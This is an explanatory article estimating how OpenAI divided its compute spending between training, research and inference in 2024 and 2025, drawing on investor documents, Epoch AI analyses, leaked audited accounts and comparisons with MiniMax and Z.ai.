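# How OpenAI divides its compute spending between training, research and inference

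## What do training, research and inference compute mean, and what was reported for 2024?

OpenAI is the American company that makes ChatGPT and the GPT language models behind it. Its largest expense is compute, the work done by specialised AI chips. People in the industry often measure compute by how many dollars it costs to rent the chips. OpenAI doesn't publish a regular breakdown of its compute spending. The main evidence for 2024 comes from financial documents that it shared with investors that September and that journalists then saw.

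### What OpenAI rents and what it does with it

In 2024 OpenAI owned hardly any AI chips and rented them in Microsoft's data centres instead. Microsoft was its only infrastructure supplier in 2023 and 2024, according to Neowin's *OpenAI CFO defends spending*, though it has since added several others. The figures below therefore cover OpenAI's rental costs and exclude what Microsoft spent to build and equip the data centres. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, assumes a typical rent of about $2 an hour for an H100, the standard Nvidia AI chip of the period, with a plausible range of $1.50 to $3. At $2, a billion dollars buys 500 million chip-hours, enough to run roughly 57,000 H100s continuously for a year.

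Training is the process of making a model. Chips work through an enormous amount of text and other data in batches, and after each batch they adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that its predictions get slightly better. A run that directly produces the model customers get is called a final training run. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024.

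Before committing that many chips for months, research teams train other, usually smaller models to test whether a new design or mix of data works, and whether it still works as the model grows. These experimental runs, often called "derisking runs", produce models that customers never use, and are the clearest example of research compute.

Inference means running a finished model for users. When somebody asks ChatGPT to summarise a contract, chips in a data centre compute the reply, and OpenAI pays for the chip time whether or not that person has a subscription. Inference spending grows with every question, unlike the cost of a training run, which is the same however many people later use the model.

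R&D compute covers training, research and generating synthetic data, which is text that one model writes for training another.

### The figures for 2024

The Information and The New York Times reported on the investor documents, and Epoch AI compiled their reporting. OpenAI's compute expenses for 2024 were $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, with the research figure amortised over "multiple years". The documents date from September, so the figures for the last quarter were projections.

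Amortising a cost means spreading it over several years in the accounts instead of recording it all when it arises. If OpenAI spent $2 billion on experiments in 2024 and amortised it over two years, its figures would show $1 billion in 2024 and $1 billion in 2025. There is a reasonable case for doing this, because what a team learns from an experiment can go into several later models. But working out how much compute OpenAI actually used in 2024 requires undoing the amortisation, and the reports do not give the number of years.

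Epoch AI assumed two, which turns the $1 billion into $2 billion of research compute. It then added the $3 billion for training and reported a single figure of $5 billion for R&D compute, because nobody outside OpenAI knows which spending the company counts as training and which as research. OpenAI certainly plans for the two separately. The Decoder's *OpenAI investors face high risks, internal forecasts show*, which summarises The Information's analysis of OpenAI financial documents, gives 2026 forecasts of $10 billion for training and $5 billion for research. Adding $1.8 billion for inference to the $5 billion of R&D compute gives a 2024 total of $6.8 billion, or about $7 billion.

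The two-year assumption is a guess. Each extra year adds a billion dollars to R&D and nothing to inference.

| Amortisation period | Research | All R&D compute | Total compute | R&D share | Inference share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One year | $1 billion | $4 billion | $5.8 billion | 69% | 31% |
| Two years (Epoch AI) | $2 billion | $5 billion | $6.8 billion | 74% | 26% |
| Three years | $3 billion | $6 billion | $7.8 billion | 77% | 23% |

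Strictly, "multiple years" rules out the first row, but that row also covers another reading of the reports, in which $1 billion was everything OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, before any amortisation. The estimate for 2024 would also be lower if OpenAI was already amortising research in 2023. Part of the $1 billion charge for 2024 would then belong to the previous year's experiments, so doubling it would overstate what the company spent in 2024. For example, if OpenAI spent $500 million on research compute in 2023, a two-year schedule would put the 2024 figure at $1.5 billion, not $2 billion.

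Total compute spending could be higher or lower by a billion dollars or more, but the R&D share would barely change. Even excluding research compute, OpenAI's spending on training would exceed its spending on inference, at $3 billion to $1.8 billion.

The inference figure has a larger gap. Microsoft licenses OpenAI's models for its own products, such as Copilot and Azure, and Epoch AI presumes that the $1.8 billion excludes what Microsoft spent on running them. It thinks those costs were significant but perhaps smaller than OpenAI's own, since OpenAI's products reportedly bring in more revenue than Microsoft's equivalents. If the two companies' costs were equal, inference on OpenAI's models would have cost $3.6 billion against $5 billion for R&D compute. Inference would then be 42% of the combined bill, compared with 26% when only OpenAI's spending is counted. Both percentages are relevant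 when the split is used to describe how the world uses OpenAI's models rather than how OpenAI spends its money.

Epoch AI does not consider the documents OpenAI wrote for its investors completely reliable, but it checked them against revenue and found them plausible. OpenAI took in about $3.7 billion in 2024 and by most reports lost heavily, so its total costs must have been well above $4 billion, which fits a compute bill of around $6 billion. An inference bill of $1.8 billion would leave about half of revenue. The Decoder gives OpenAI's gross margin, the share of revenue left after all the direct costs of serving customers, as 41%. If that margin applies to 2024, direct costs were about $2.2 billion, enough to cover $1.8 billion of inference and some $400 million of other direct costs.

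*AI Leadership Makes for a Difficult Balance Sheet* (2024) cites a separate estimate by The Information, based on anonymous sources, that put OpenAI's operating expenses for the year at up to $8.5 billion. Every total in the table fits within that amount, though the three-year total only just fits once $700 million of personnel costs are added. Accounts that leaked later show $7.81 billion of R&D expense and $2.65 billion of cost of revenue for 2024, according to TechSpot, but both figures include costs other than compute.

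The price of the compute is less certain than these checks might suggest. Microsoft was both OpenAI's cloud provider and a major investor, and according to The Decoder, it appears to have offset some cloud costs against its investment through credits. OpenAI therefore did not always pay for compute in cash, and it may not have paid the market rate. At Epoch AI's typical rent, $6.8 billion corresponds to about 390,000 H100s running all year. The estimate falls to about 260,000 at $3 an hour and rises to about 520,000 at $1.50.

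The $3 billion for training is the most quoted of these figures, and it is sometimes wrongly given as the price of a single model. Between the spring of 2024 and the spring of 2025, OpenAI released or announced many models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.5, the video generator Sora Turbo and several "o-series" reasoning models. The final training runs for all of them together took only a minority of R&D compute. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* says that most of the 2024 compute went to experiments. If that is right, experiments took more than $3.4 billion of the $6.8 billion total. The research line is only $2 billion, so the "training" line must include more than $1.4 billion of experiments.

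The $3 billion also isn't the whole cost of developing models, because it excludes research, which adds between $1 billion and $3 billion. It is best read as one of two R&D categories, and only OpenAI knows where it draws the line between them.

### Whether the categories still hold

Peter Hoeschele, who runs OpenAI's Stargate data-centre team, thinks the division between training and inference is out of date. At an event reported by The Information, Clay Magouyrk, co-chief executive of the cloud company Oracle, asked him how OpenAI allocates compute between training its models and running them for more than 800 million users. "Let's stop talking about training versus inference," Hoeschele replied. OpenAI used to stop training a model at some point, but now, he said, the models are ideally always running, "constantly going through sampling and training", and improving.

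The Information took Hoeschele to be referring to test-time compute, the practice of letting a model use more computation while it works on an answer. That is surely part of the explanation, but by itself it only increases spending on inference. The phrase "sampling and training" fits reinforcement learning, which involves both inference and training. The model writes many attempts at a problem, such as a mathematics question with a known answer. A grader scores the attempts, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the better ones more likely, and the process repeats. Writing the attempts is sampling, and it requires much the same computation as answering a customer. If an R&D budget includes a lot of reinforcement learning, part of it is therefore spent on inference.

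Synthetic data adds to this, since a model has to write the text before another can train on it. Monitoring models also adds to it. The Rundown AI reports an OpenAI estimate from August 2026 that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored, with wide variation between workloads.

The effect was probably modest in 2024, at least in the models OpenAI released. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training for the o-series, the models for which OpenAI relied most on reinforcement learning, used between 1% and 30% as much compute as the models they were built on. There is no comparable figure for the experiments, where much of the sampling may have happened.

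By 2026 R&D was also using inference in another way, because researchers had begun to hand much of their work to coding agents, which are models that write and run software for them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the median member of the company's research organisation, ranked by agent usage, used more than $600 of inference a day, and the member at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Both figures are based on API prices, which are what OpenAI charges outside developers. The agents worked 3.1 standard eight-hour days for every one worked by a human.

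Willison (2026), describing OpenAI's chart, reads the median as rising from close to zero in February to about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. He guesses that the last jump came when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (October 2026), Edelman and Emberson fitted growth rates to the researchers' usage, allowing the rate to change at a breakpoint, and found that usage had recently been doubling roughly every month.

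A monthly doubling multiplies usage by about 4,000 in a year, so it cannot last long. The amounts were also still small for OpenAI. If half of all researchers used at least $600 a day and a tenth used at least $7,000, the average was at least $940. For every thousand researchers, that makes about $235 million over 250 working days, under 5% of the $5 billion that Epoch AI estimates for R&D compute in 2024. The actual average could be much higher if a few researchers used far more, but these figures are at list prices, and running the models presumably costs OpenAI less. Usage was, however, growing much faster than OpenAI's total compute spending, which has been growing about threefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. With usage doubling every month, $235 million a year would have reached $5 billion in four or five months.

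The dollar split is still meaningful because it sorts compute by purpose. A chip-hour counts as inference compute if it produces an answer for a user, and as R&D compute if it produces a practice attempt for reinforcement learning or is used to debug a researcher's code, even though the chip does the same arithmetic in each case. The 2024 figures measure how much OpenAI spent on serving the models it had and how much on developing better ones. They have always been a poor guide to how much computation went into adjusting weights.

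The boundary between training and research looks much weaker, which supports Epoch AI's decision to merge them. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. OpenAI found that the chips allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59.2% over the following week, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop as researchers switched to other work.

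OpenAI still seems to plan compute for R&D separately from compute for serving users. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company trains frontier models on premium hardware and serves high-volume workloads on cheaper infrastructure. SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that Friar did not name the cheaper chips, and that they could be the same ones, since the most advanced processors are often the cheapest per unit of work. Her statement is therefore better evidence of how OpenAI budgets than of whether it uses separate machines.

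Hoeschele's objection would be stronger if models began learning directly from their work for customers. The same chip-hour would then be used both to answer a question and to improve the model, so any division of its cost between R&D and inference would be an accounting convention.

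## How much of the R&D compute trains the models that are released?

About a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024 went to the final training runs of the models it released. Epoch AI estimates that these runs cost roughly $0.5 billion, out of $5 billion of R&D compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), a follow-up from the same institute, gives the share as 9.6%, or $480 million. The other $4.5 billion paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and training unreleased models, but nobody outside the company knows how much went to each.

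The spending covers calendar 2024, but a model usually reaches the public some months after its training run. Epoch AI therefore counted the models OpenAI released or announced between the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025, a period one quarter later than the one the spending covers. Besides the models named earlier, the list includes the December preview of o3 and updates to GPT-4o, such as its image generator.

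The shift matters mainly because of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained in 2024 and released in February 2025. Counting only models released in calendar year 2024 would have left it out and lowered the share to about 2%. There may be a smaller error in the other direction, because GPT-4o came out in the spring of 2024 and OpenAI may have paid for some of its training in 2023.

### What GPT-4.5 cost

GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the $0.5 billion. Epoch AI had better evidence about the chips used to train it than about the number of calculations they did, so it estimated the cost from the hardware: chips × days × 24 hours × price per chip-hour. The chip count comes from satellite images of Microsoft's data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, and from an outside estimate. For each input, Epoch AI gives a range, with a 10% chance that the true value is below it and a 10% chance that it is above.

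| | Low | Geometric midpoint | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 90 | 122 | 165 |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $2.12 | $3.00 |
| Cost of the run | $0.13 billion | $0.39 billion | $1.19 billion |
| Share of $5 billion | 3% | 8% | 24% |

The geometric midpoint is the square root of the product of the low and high figures. It suits inputs like these, where the true number could be twice or half the estimate.

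Even if all three inputs are at their high figures, GPT-4.5's training run took less than a quarter of R&D compute spending. It would have taken 30% if R&D compute spending were $4 billion, the smallest total consistent with the investor documents. All three inputs being that high is very unlikely, with a chance of one in a thousand if they are independent. Treating each input as log-normal (its logarithm follows a bell curve) gives an 80% range of about $0.2 billion to $0.75 billion for the cost of the run.

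### The other models

For the rest of the list, Epoch AI started from the number of calculations. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. The conversion to dollars is:

Cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. It is always well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. The factor of 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

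Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o took between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The geometric midpoint is about 2.2 × 10²⁵. An H100 chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second at the usual precision, so at 35% utilisation it does about 1.25 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. At the midpoint, the training run would need about 18 million chip-hours, which would cost $36 million at $2 each. That is less than a tenth of the central figure for GPT-4.5.

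GPT-4o mini used less, between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. The estimate for Sora Turbo has the widest range, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, which would cost $1.6 million to $160 million on the same assumptions. Epoch AI estimates that the updates of GPT-4o used between 1% and 100% of the original model's compute.

These ranges are wide, but the conclusion holds even at the high figures. If every model, including GPT-4.5, is set at its high figure and every chip-hour costs $3, the total is about $1.7 billion at 35% utilisation, or 35% of R&D compute. This total counts the o-series as one group and the GPT-4o updates as another.

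The estimate could also be too high. In a list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI uses GPT-4.5's benchmark scores to estimate its training compute at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The hardware estimate implies about 2.3 × 10²⁶ at 35% utilisation, more than three times as much. If the lower number is right, GPT-4.5 cost only about $100 million and the final runs' share falls to around 4%. The hardware estimate seems better, because estimates from benchmarks are off by a factor of 2.2 on average and will be too low for a model that performs poorly for its size, as many people thought GPT-4.5 did.

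### Two Chinese companies for comparison

OpenAI in 2024 might have been an exception. Denain and Wu could check whether it was because two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and disclosed their R&D compute spending. Both companies publish most of their models, so outsiders can estimate what the final training runs cost.

| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Final runs' share | Final runs |
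| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | January to December 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

Denain and Wu again matched spending to models released a quarter later and used the formula above. They assumed 15% to 35% utilisation for most training, lower than Epoch AI's usual figure, because the H800 chips sold in China match the H100's peak speed but have slower memory and slower links between chips.

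Denain and Wu ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs, to see how much the uncertain inputs could change the answer. In each of the 50,000 repetitions, they drew one utilisation and one price and applied them to every model, because they regard both as market conditions rather than features of a particular training run. An error in the price therefore affects all the models in the same direction and does not average out.

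The article gives two utilisation ranges for reinforcement learning, where chips spend much of their time generating attempts: 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. The simulation probably used the appendix's range, because the appendix describes the simulation itself, but the article doesn't confirm this. Cost rises as utilisation falls, and the geometric midpoints of the ranges are 10% and about 3%, so reinforcement learning would cost roughly three times as much under the appendix's range. The effect on the final runs' share of R&D compute depends on how large a part of those runs it was. If it made up a tenth of the cost of Z.ai's final runs under the higher range, switching to the lower one would raise the company's share from 12% to 15%.

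MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that it cost $18 million, with a 90% range of $5 million to $51 million. They think this is reasonable because the Hailuo models brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue in 2025. Excluding Hailuo's final runs lowers the company's share to 12.2%, close to the other two. But this is too low, because the R&D total still includes Hailuo's experiments. If Hailuo's share of R&D matched its share of revenue, the figure for MiniMax's other models would be about 18%.

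Z.ai's share may be too high, because its disclosed total covers only the compute it bought from outside providers. The company also owns some hardware, and the total omits any research done on it.

All these percentages are shares of spending, and Denain and Wu warn against reading them as shares of operations. A final run keeps its chips busy for months. Experiments fail, wait for one another and need debugging, which leaves chips idle while OpenAI still pays rent on them. Suppose OpenAI's final runs achieved 35% utilisation and everything else in R&D achieved 20%. Final runs would then account for about 16% of R&D operations but only 9.6% of R&D compute spending.

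### What it costs to follow

The quoted cost of training a frontier model usually covers only its final run. In 2024, OpenAI spent more than nine dollars on other R&D compute for every dollar it spent on final runs. This doesn't mean GPT-4.5 cost $4 billion, since the same experiments also served other models, some of them not yet released. But a company starting from nothing with a budget of $400 million to develop its own GPT-4.5 would have run out of money long before the final run.

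A company that already knew what worked might need much less R&D compute. It could learn this by reading the leaders' papers, hiring their staff, studying how their models behave, or training on text those models generated (distillation). If so, followers should spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs than leaders do.

MiniMax seems to fit this prediction. Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models for distillation. Z.ai does not clearly fit, because its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu conclude that three companies with wide error ranges are not strong evidence either way, and the Hailuo problem weakens the evidence from MiniMax.

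Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute probably can't make up the difference by copying, even though copying can be fast. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding model, within seven months of its release, and several companies had reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. But a follower that learned every technique on release day would still need perhaps three months to train its own model, and the leader would keep improving during that time. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their models.

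Distillation looks more promising. The article's best guess is that it lets a follower reach broadly similar abilities with several times less compute. It also needs little data. About 4 billion tokens (word fragments) were enough to distil the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models, and MiniMax may have taken 100 billion from Claude. However, smaller copies lose more of the original's ability. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Leading companies can also keep their best models away from would-be copiers.

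The 2024 figures show a limit to what a company can save by copying alone. A follower with a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute could have matched its final training runs only by doing no experiments. MiniMax and Z.ai had about 3% and 4% as much R&D compute as OpenAI, and both still spent most of their money on things other than final runs.

### Making the final run bigger

A company can enlarge its final runs by increasing its R&D budget or by giving them a larger share of it. With 10% of $5 billion, OpenAI had $0.5 billion for final runs. Raising the share to 30% would have tripled that to $1.5 billion, at the fairly low cost of cutting everything else from $4.5 billion to $3.5 billion. If the share stayed the same, a year of growth in OpenAI's total compute spending at the recent pace would enlarge final runs by about as much.

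But tripling final runs' share of the budget a second time would bring it to 90%, leaving little for the experiments researchers use to decide what to train. After the first tripling, final runs can grow only as fast as the budget.

A training run also needs all its chips at once, which can be a tighter limit than money. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025. Each earlier generation of GPT had used roughly a hundred times as much training compute as the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue this trend. He estimates that such a run would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which he says "would be pretty irresponsible" when the company also needs them for users and experiments.

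At $2 per GPU-hour and 35% utilisation, a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP costs about $1.6 billion. OpenAI's projected R&D compute for 2025 was about $9 billion, so the company could have paid for the run, but it was limited by chips.

### GPT-5 and GPT-6

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and its final training run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) calls this very likely, although the exact numbers are uncertain. No earlier GPT model had used less training compute than its predecessor. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion to about $9 billion in 2025. If GPT-5's final run cost less than the central estimate for GPT-4.5's, it accounted for under 5% of the 2025 spending.

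The reason is that training changed. Pre-training teaches a model to predict enormous amounts of text, and post-training shapes it for particular uses. Until recently, most language models used about a hundred times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to produce reasoning models by using reinforcement learning in post-training. Epoch AI estimates that these methods can match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training performs no better than one with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training.

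OpenAI could in principle have applied the new post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the data and the compute for experiments. Post-training needs a lot of testing, which is slower and more expensive on a large model. OpenAI also faced competition from Anthropic, whose models were better at coding. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve to users, though Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered.

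So the final run shrank while the experiments behind it probably grew. Judged by the size of its flagship training run, OpenAI would have seemed to be cutting back on research. The case also shows that the 9.6% share can change, because OpenAI sets it according to whether the next dollar would help more in a bigger run or in finding better training methods.

The boundary of a final training run is also becoming less clear. Epoch AI gives the example of a large model that generates training data for a smaller one, and asks whether the smaller model's training compute should include the compute used to train the larger one.

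Epoch AI predicted in the same article that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It reasoned that companies were increasing post-training so fast that it would soon use as much compute as pre-training, and that a better model would then require a bigger training run again. The prediction seems to have been right. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that when the model came out in September 2026, OpenAI said it came from the company's largest training run ever, on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would not discuss the model's size or design in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*.

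The chips were from Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation. Each is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so 100,000 of them equal about 250,000 H100s, four times the central estimate for GPT-4.5. The length of the run and the price of the chips are not public. If the run lasted 122 days, as in the central case for GPT-4.5, and each chip cost $5 an hour, 2.5 times the $2 assumed for an H100, the run cost about $1.5 billion.

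That would be several times what GPT-4.5 cost, but OpenAI's budget has grown even faster. The company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Even if only a third of that went to R&D, Astra's final run would have taken about 9% of the R&D spending, close to the share that all final runs together took in 2024.

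Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that 400,000 chips will come online for Astra's successor, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). On the same assumptions, a training run using all of them would cost about $6 billion. That is more than a third of OpenAI's 2026 budget for R&D compute, or about 12% of a budget three times as large.

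## How was the spending divided in 2025, and why do the accounts disagree?

OpenAI's compute spending more than doubled in 2025, and the share spent on inference grew. R&D took about three-quarters of the spending in 2024, but sources disagree about its share in 2025. Press reports imply that R&D and inference each took about half, while accounts that leaked in June 2026 suggest that R&D took closer to three-fifths.

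### The press reports

OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, up from $6.8 billion, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) put R&D compute at $8.3 billion, a little under the earlier projection of $9 billion. That leaves $8.0 billion for inference, close to the "over $8bn" they cite from The Information. R&D's share is 51%, and Epoch AI concluded in September 2026 that the 2025 split was roughly even.

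Sevilla and colleagues also worked out inference from OpenAI's gross margin. The company reportedly kept 33% of its revenue after paying for inference, and its revenue was $13.1 billion:

$13.1 billion × (1 − 0.33) = $8.8 billion

This is a weak check because the 33% presumably comes from the same internal finances as the $8 billion. The match shows that the reports are consistent with each other, but both could be wrong. If inference did cost $8.8 billion out of $16.3 billion, R&D's share falls to 46%.

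Nearly half of the inference spending went on free users. The Information reported about $4.5 billion for paying users, which leaves around $4 billion for free ones. This split explains why a much higher margin also circulated. According to The Information, OpenAI's "compute margin" rose from 52% at the end of 2024 to about 70% in October 2025, but that margin deducts only the cost of serving paying users. The $4.5 billion is 34% of the year's revenue, so the average compute margin was about 66%, which is plausible for a year in which it rose from 52% to 70%. Deducting the cost of free users' inference as well lowers it to roughly 33%.

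A separate estimate gives the $16.3 billion total some support. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI used Nvidia's sales to work out which chips that power was probably running, and estimated a fleet equivalent to 1.74 million H100s. Its estimate based on the $16.3 billion and typical rental prices was 1.64 million. However, the 90% range for the power-based estimate is 1.25 million to 2.19 million, so the bill could have been two or three billion dollars higher.

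### The audited accounts

The rival figures come from OpenAI's audited accounts. Zitron (2026) published them in June 2026 in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and the Financial Times independently verified the documents. The newspaper also reported matching totals, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026).

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
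| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $3.70 billion | $13.07 billion | 3.5× |
| Cost of revenue | $2.65 billion | $7.50 billion | 2.8× |
| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion | 2.5× |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion | 5.2× |
| General and administrative | $0.91 billion | $1.57 billion | 1.7× |
| Total costs | $12.48 billion | $34.0 billion | 2.7× |
| Operating loss | $8.78 billion | $20.92 billion | 2.4× |

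Cost of revenue covers the direct costs of delivering a product, including at least part of inference. The R&D line, $19.18 billion in 2025, pays for researchers as well as compute, so R&D's 72% share of the two lines combined is not its share of compute. Before the accounts leaked, Sevilla and colleagues had estimated R&D spending at about $15 billion, with $8.3 billion for AI compute, $4.6 billion for staff, $1 billion for data and the rest for offices and other computing costs such as networking. The audited line is $4 billion higher than their total, and the published figures don't show whether the extra went on people, data or chips.

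The payments to Microsoft are more useful, because OpenAI mainly buys computing from it. Microsoft charged OpenAI $17.2 billion in 2025. OpenAI recorded $10.59 billion of that as R&D (62%), $6.05 billion as cost of revenue (35%), $0.53 billion as sales and marketing (3%) and $42 million as administration. Zitron thinks the R&D charge is most likely for training. It presumably covers experiments too, since they run on the same rented chips.

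### Why the two don't match

Microsoft alone charged $0.9 billion more than OpenAI's reported cloud bill from all its suppliers. Late revisions or different definitions could explain that small gap. It is harder to explain why Microsoft's R&D charge is $2.3 billion above the press-based figure of $8.3 billion for all R&D compute. Adding the R&D that OpenAI ran on other companies' chips would widen this gap. If $8.3 billion is right, at least $2.3 billion of Microsoft's R&D charge was for something other than AI compute. Storage, networking and ordinary processors could be part of it, but Sevilla and colleagues put such costs at only about $0.6 billion for all of R&D.

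Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue is a likely complication. Sevilla and colleagues describe a deal in which OpenAI pays Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, although neither company has publicly confirmed the rate. For 2025, that would be $2.6 billion. They note that accountants would usually treat such a payment as a direct cost of sales. It is unclear whether OpenAI does so, or whether Microsoft's $6.05 billion includes the payment.

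The numbers fit the conjecture quite well. Subtracting $2.6 billion from the $7.5 billion cost of revenue leaves $4.9 billion, close to the $4.5 billion reported for paying users' inference. Subtracting it from Microsoft's $17.2 billion leaves $14.6 billion, which is $1.7 billion less than the press total, and the difference could be spending with other cloud companies. But although this adjustment reconciles the two totals best, it widens the disagreement about the split. A revenue share isn't spending on compute, so removing it cuts Microsoft's inference figure from $6.6 billion to $4.0 billion, counting the sales and marketing charge as inference, and raises R&D's share to 73%.

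The $4 billion for free users' inference can't all be in cost of revenue, because it and paying users' inference add up to at least $8 billion, and cost of revenue was only $7.5 billion. Sevilla and colleagues guess that OpenAI books it under sales and marketing, since free use is its main form of advertising. They based this on a discrepancy in The Information's reporting, which first put sales and marketing at $300 million for 2024, but later said that the $2 billion spent in the first half of 2025 was nearly double the total for 2024. The audited 2024 figure of $1.11 billion matches the later report, so the earlier one left out some large cost. Free users' inference is a good candidate, and the fivefold growth in sales and marketing in 2025 also fits this explanation.

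Microsoft's charges cast doubt on this guess, because only $527 million of them fell under sales and marketing. OpenAI would have had to serve nearly all its free users through other suppliers, at a cost of about $3.5 billion. The accounts don't rule this out, because $5.2 billion of the sales and marketing line went to companies other than Microsoft or to OpenAI's own staff. But adding $3.5 billion to Microsoft's $14.6 billion gives at least $18.1 billion of compute, well above the press total. OpenAI could instead have booked some free use as R&D, perhaps because the conversations help to improve its models. That would account for the $2.3 billion gap, but there is no direct evidence for it.

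OpenAI also had other suppliers. Epoch AI lists Oracle and CoreWeave beside Microsoft as the main ones by 2026, and CoreWeave has disclosed $22 billion in contracts signed with OpenAI in 2025. OpenAI's payments to these suppliers that year are not public. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* calculates that about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue went to Microsoft. That leaves about $1.5 billion of it for all other suppliers and for expenses such as customer support. For the overall split to be even, the other suppliers must have provided $4 billion more compute for inference than for R&D.

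Credits and timing might explain some of the remaining difference. Microsoft appears to have offset part of OpenAI's cloud costs against its investment. If the press total counts only cash and the accounts record the full price, the accounts will be higher. Nobody outside the two companies knows whether this happened in 2025. The accounts do show a timing difference, because at the end of the year OpenAI had recorded $3.64 billion that it owed Microsoft but had not yet paid. Some of that amount may have replaced similar debts from the year before.

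| How to read the 2025 figures | R&D compute | Inference | R&D share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Press reports | $8.3 billion | $8.0 billion | 51% |
| Microsoft's R&D charge, with press figures for paid and free inference | $10.6 billion | $8.5 billion | 55% |
| Microsoft's charges as recorded | $10.6 billion | $6.6 billion | 62% |
| Microsoft's charges without a 20% revenue share | $10.6 billion | $4.0 billion | 73% |

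The 73% is probably too high, because it leaves out inference on other companies' chips and is right only if the press figure for inference is twice the true one. The 51% would mean that a large part of Microsoft's R&D charge was for something else. A share of 55% to 60% looks most likely. It fits the audited R&D charge and most of the reported inference, but implies a total nearer $19 billion than $16 billion. A total of $19 billion would correspond to about 2 million H100s by the method Epoch AI used for the $16.3 billion, which is within the range implied by OpenAI's power figures.

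The direction of change since 2024 is more certain than its size. Zitron's article doesn't break down Microsoft's charges for 2024, so there is no earlier figure to compare with the 62%. But in the audited accounts, cost of revenue grew faster than R&D, and sales and marketing, which may include free users' inference, grew fastest.

### The inference that Microsoft pays for

Until 2026, Microsoft paid for the compute when it ran OpenAI's models for its own customers. It kept most of the revenue and passed about 20% to OpenAI, which counted that share as its own revenue and recorded no compute cost for these sales. OpenAI stopped receiving the share after the two companies renegotiated in April 2026.

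Epoch AI's high estimate is that this inference used chips equal to about 25% of OpenAI's own fleet. If spending was proportional, it would have cost about $4.1 billion in 2025. Adding that to the press figures raises inference to $12.1 billion and lowers R&D's share from 51% to 41%. Adding 25% to Microsoft's recorded charges lowers the share from 62% to 49%. So under either account, R&D might have used less than half of all the compute spent on OpenAI's models.

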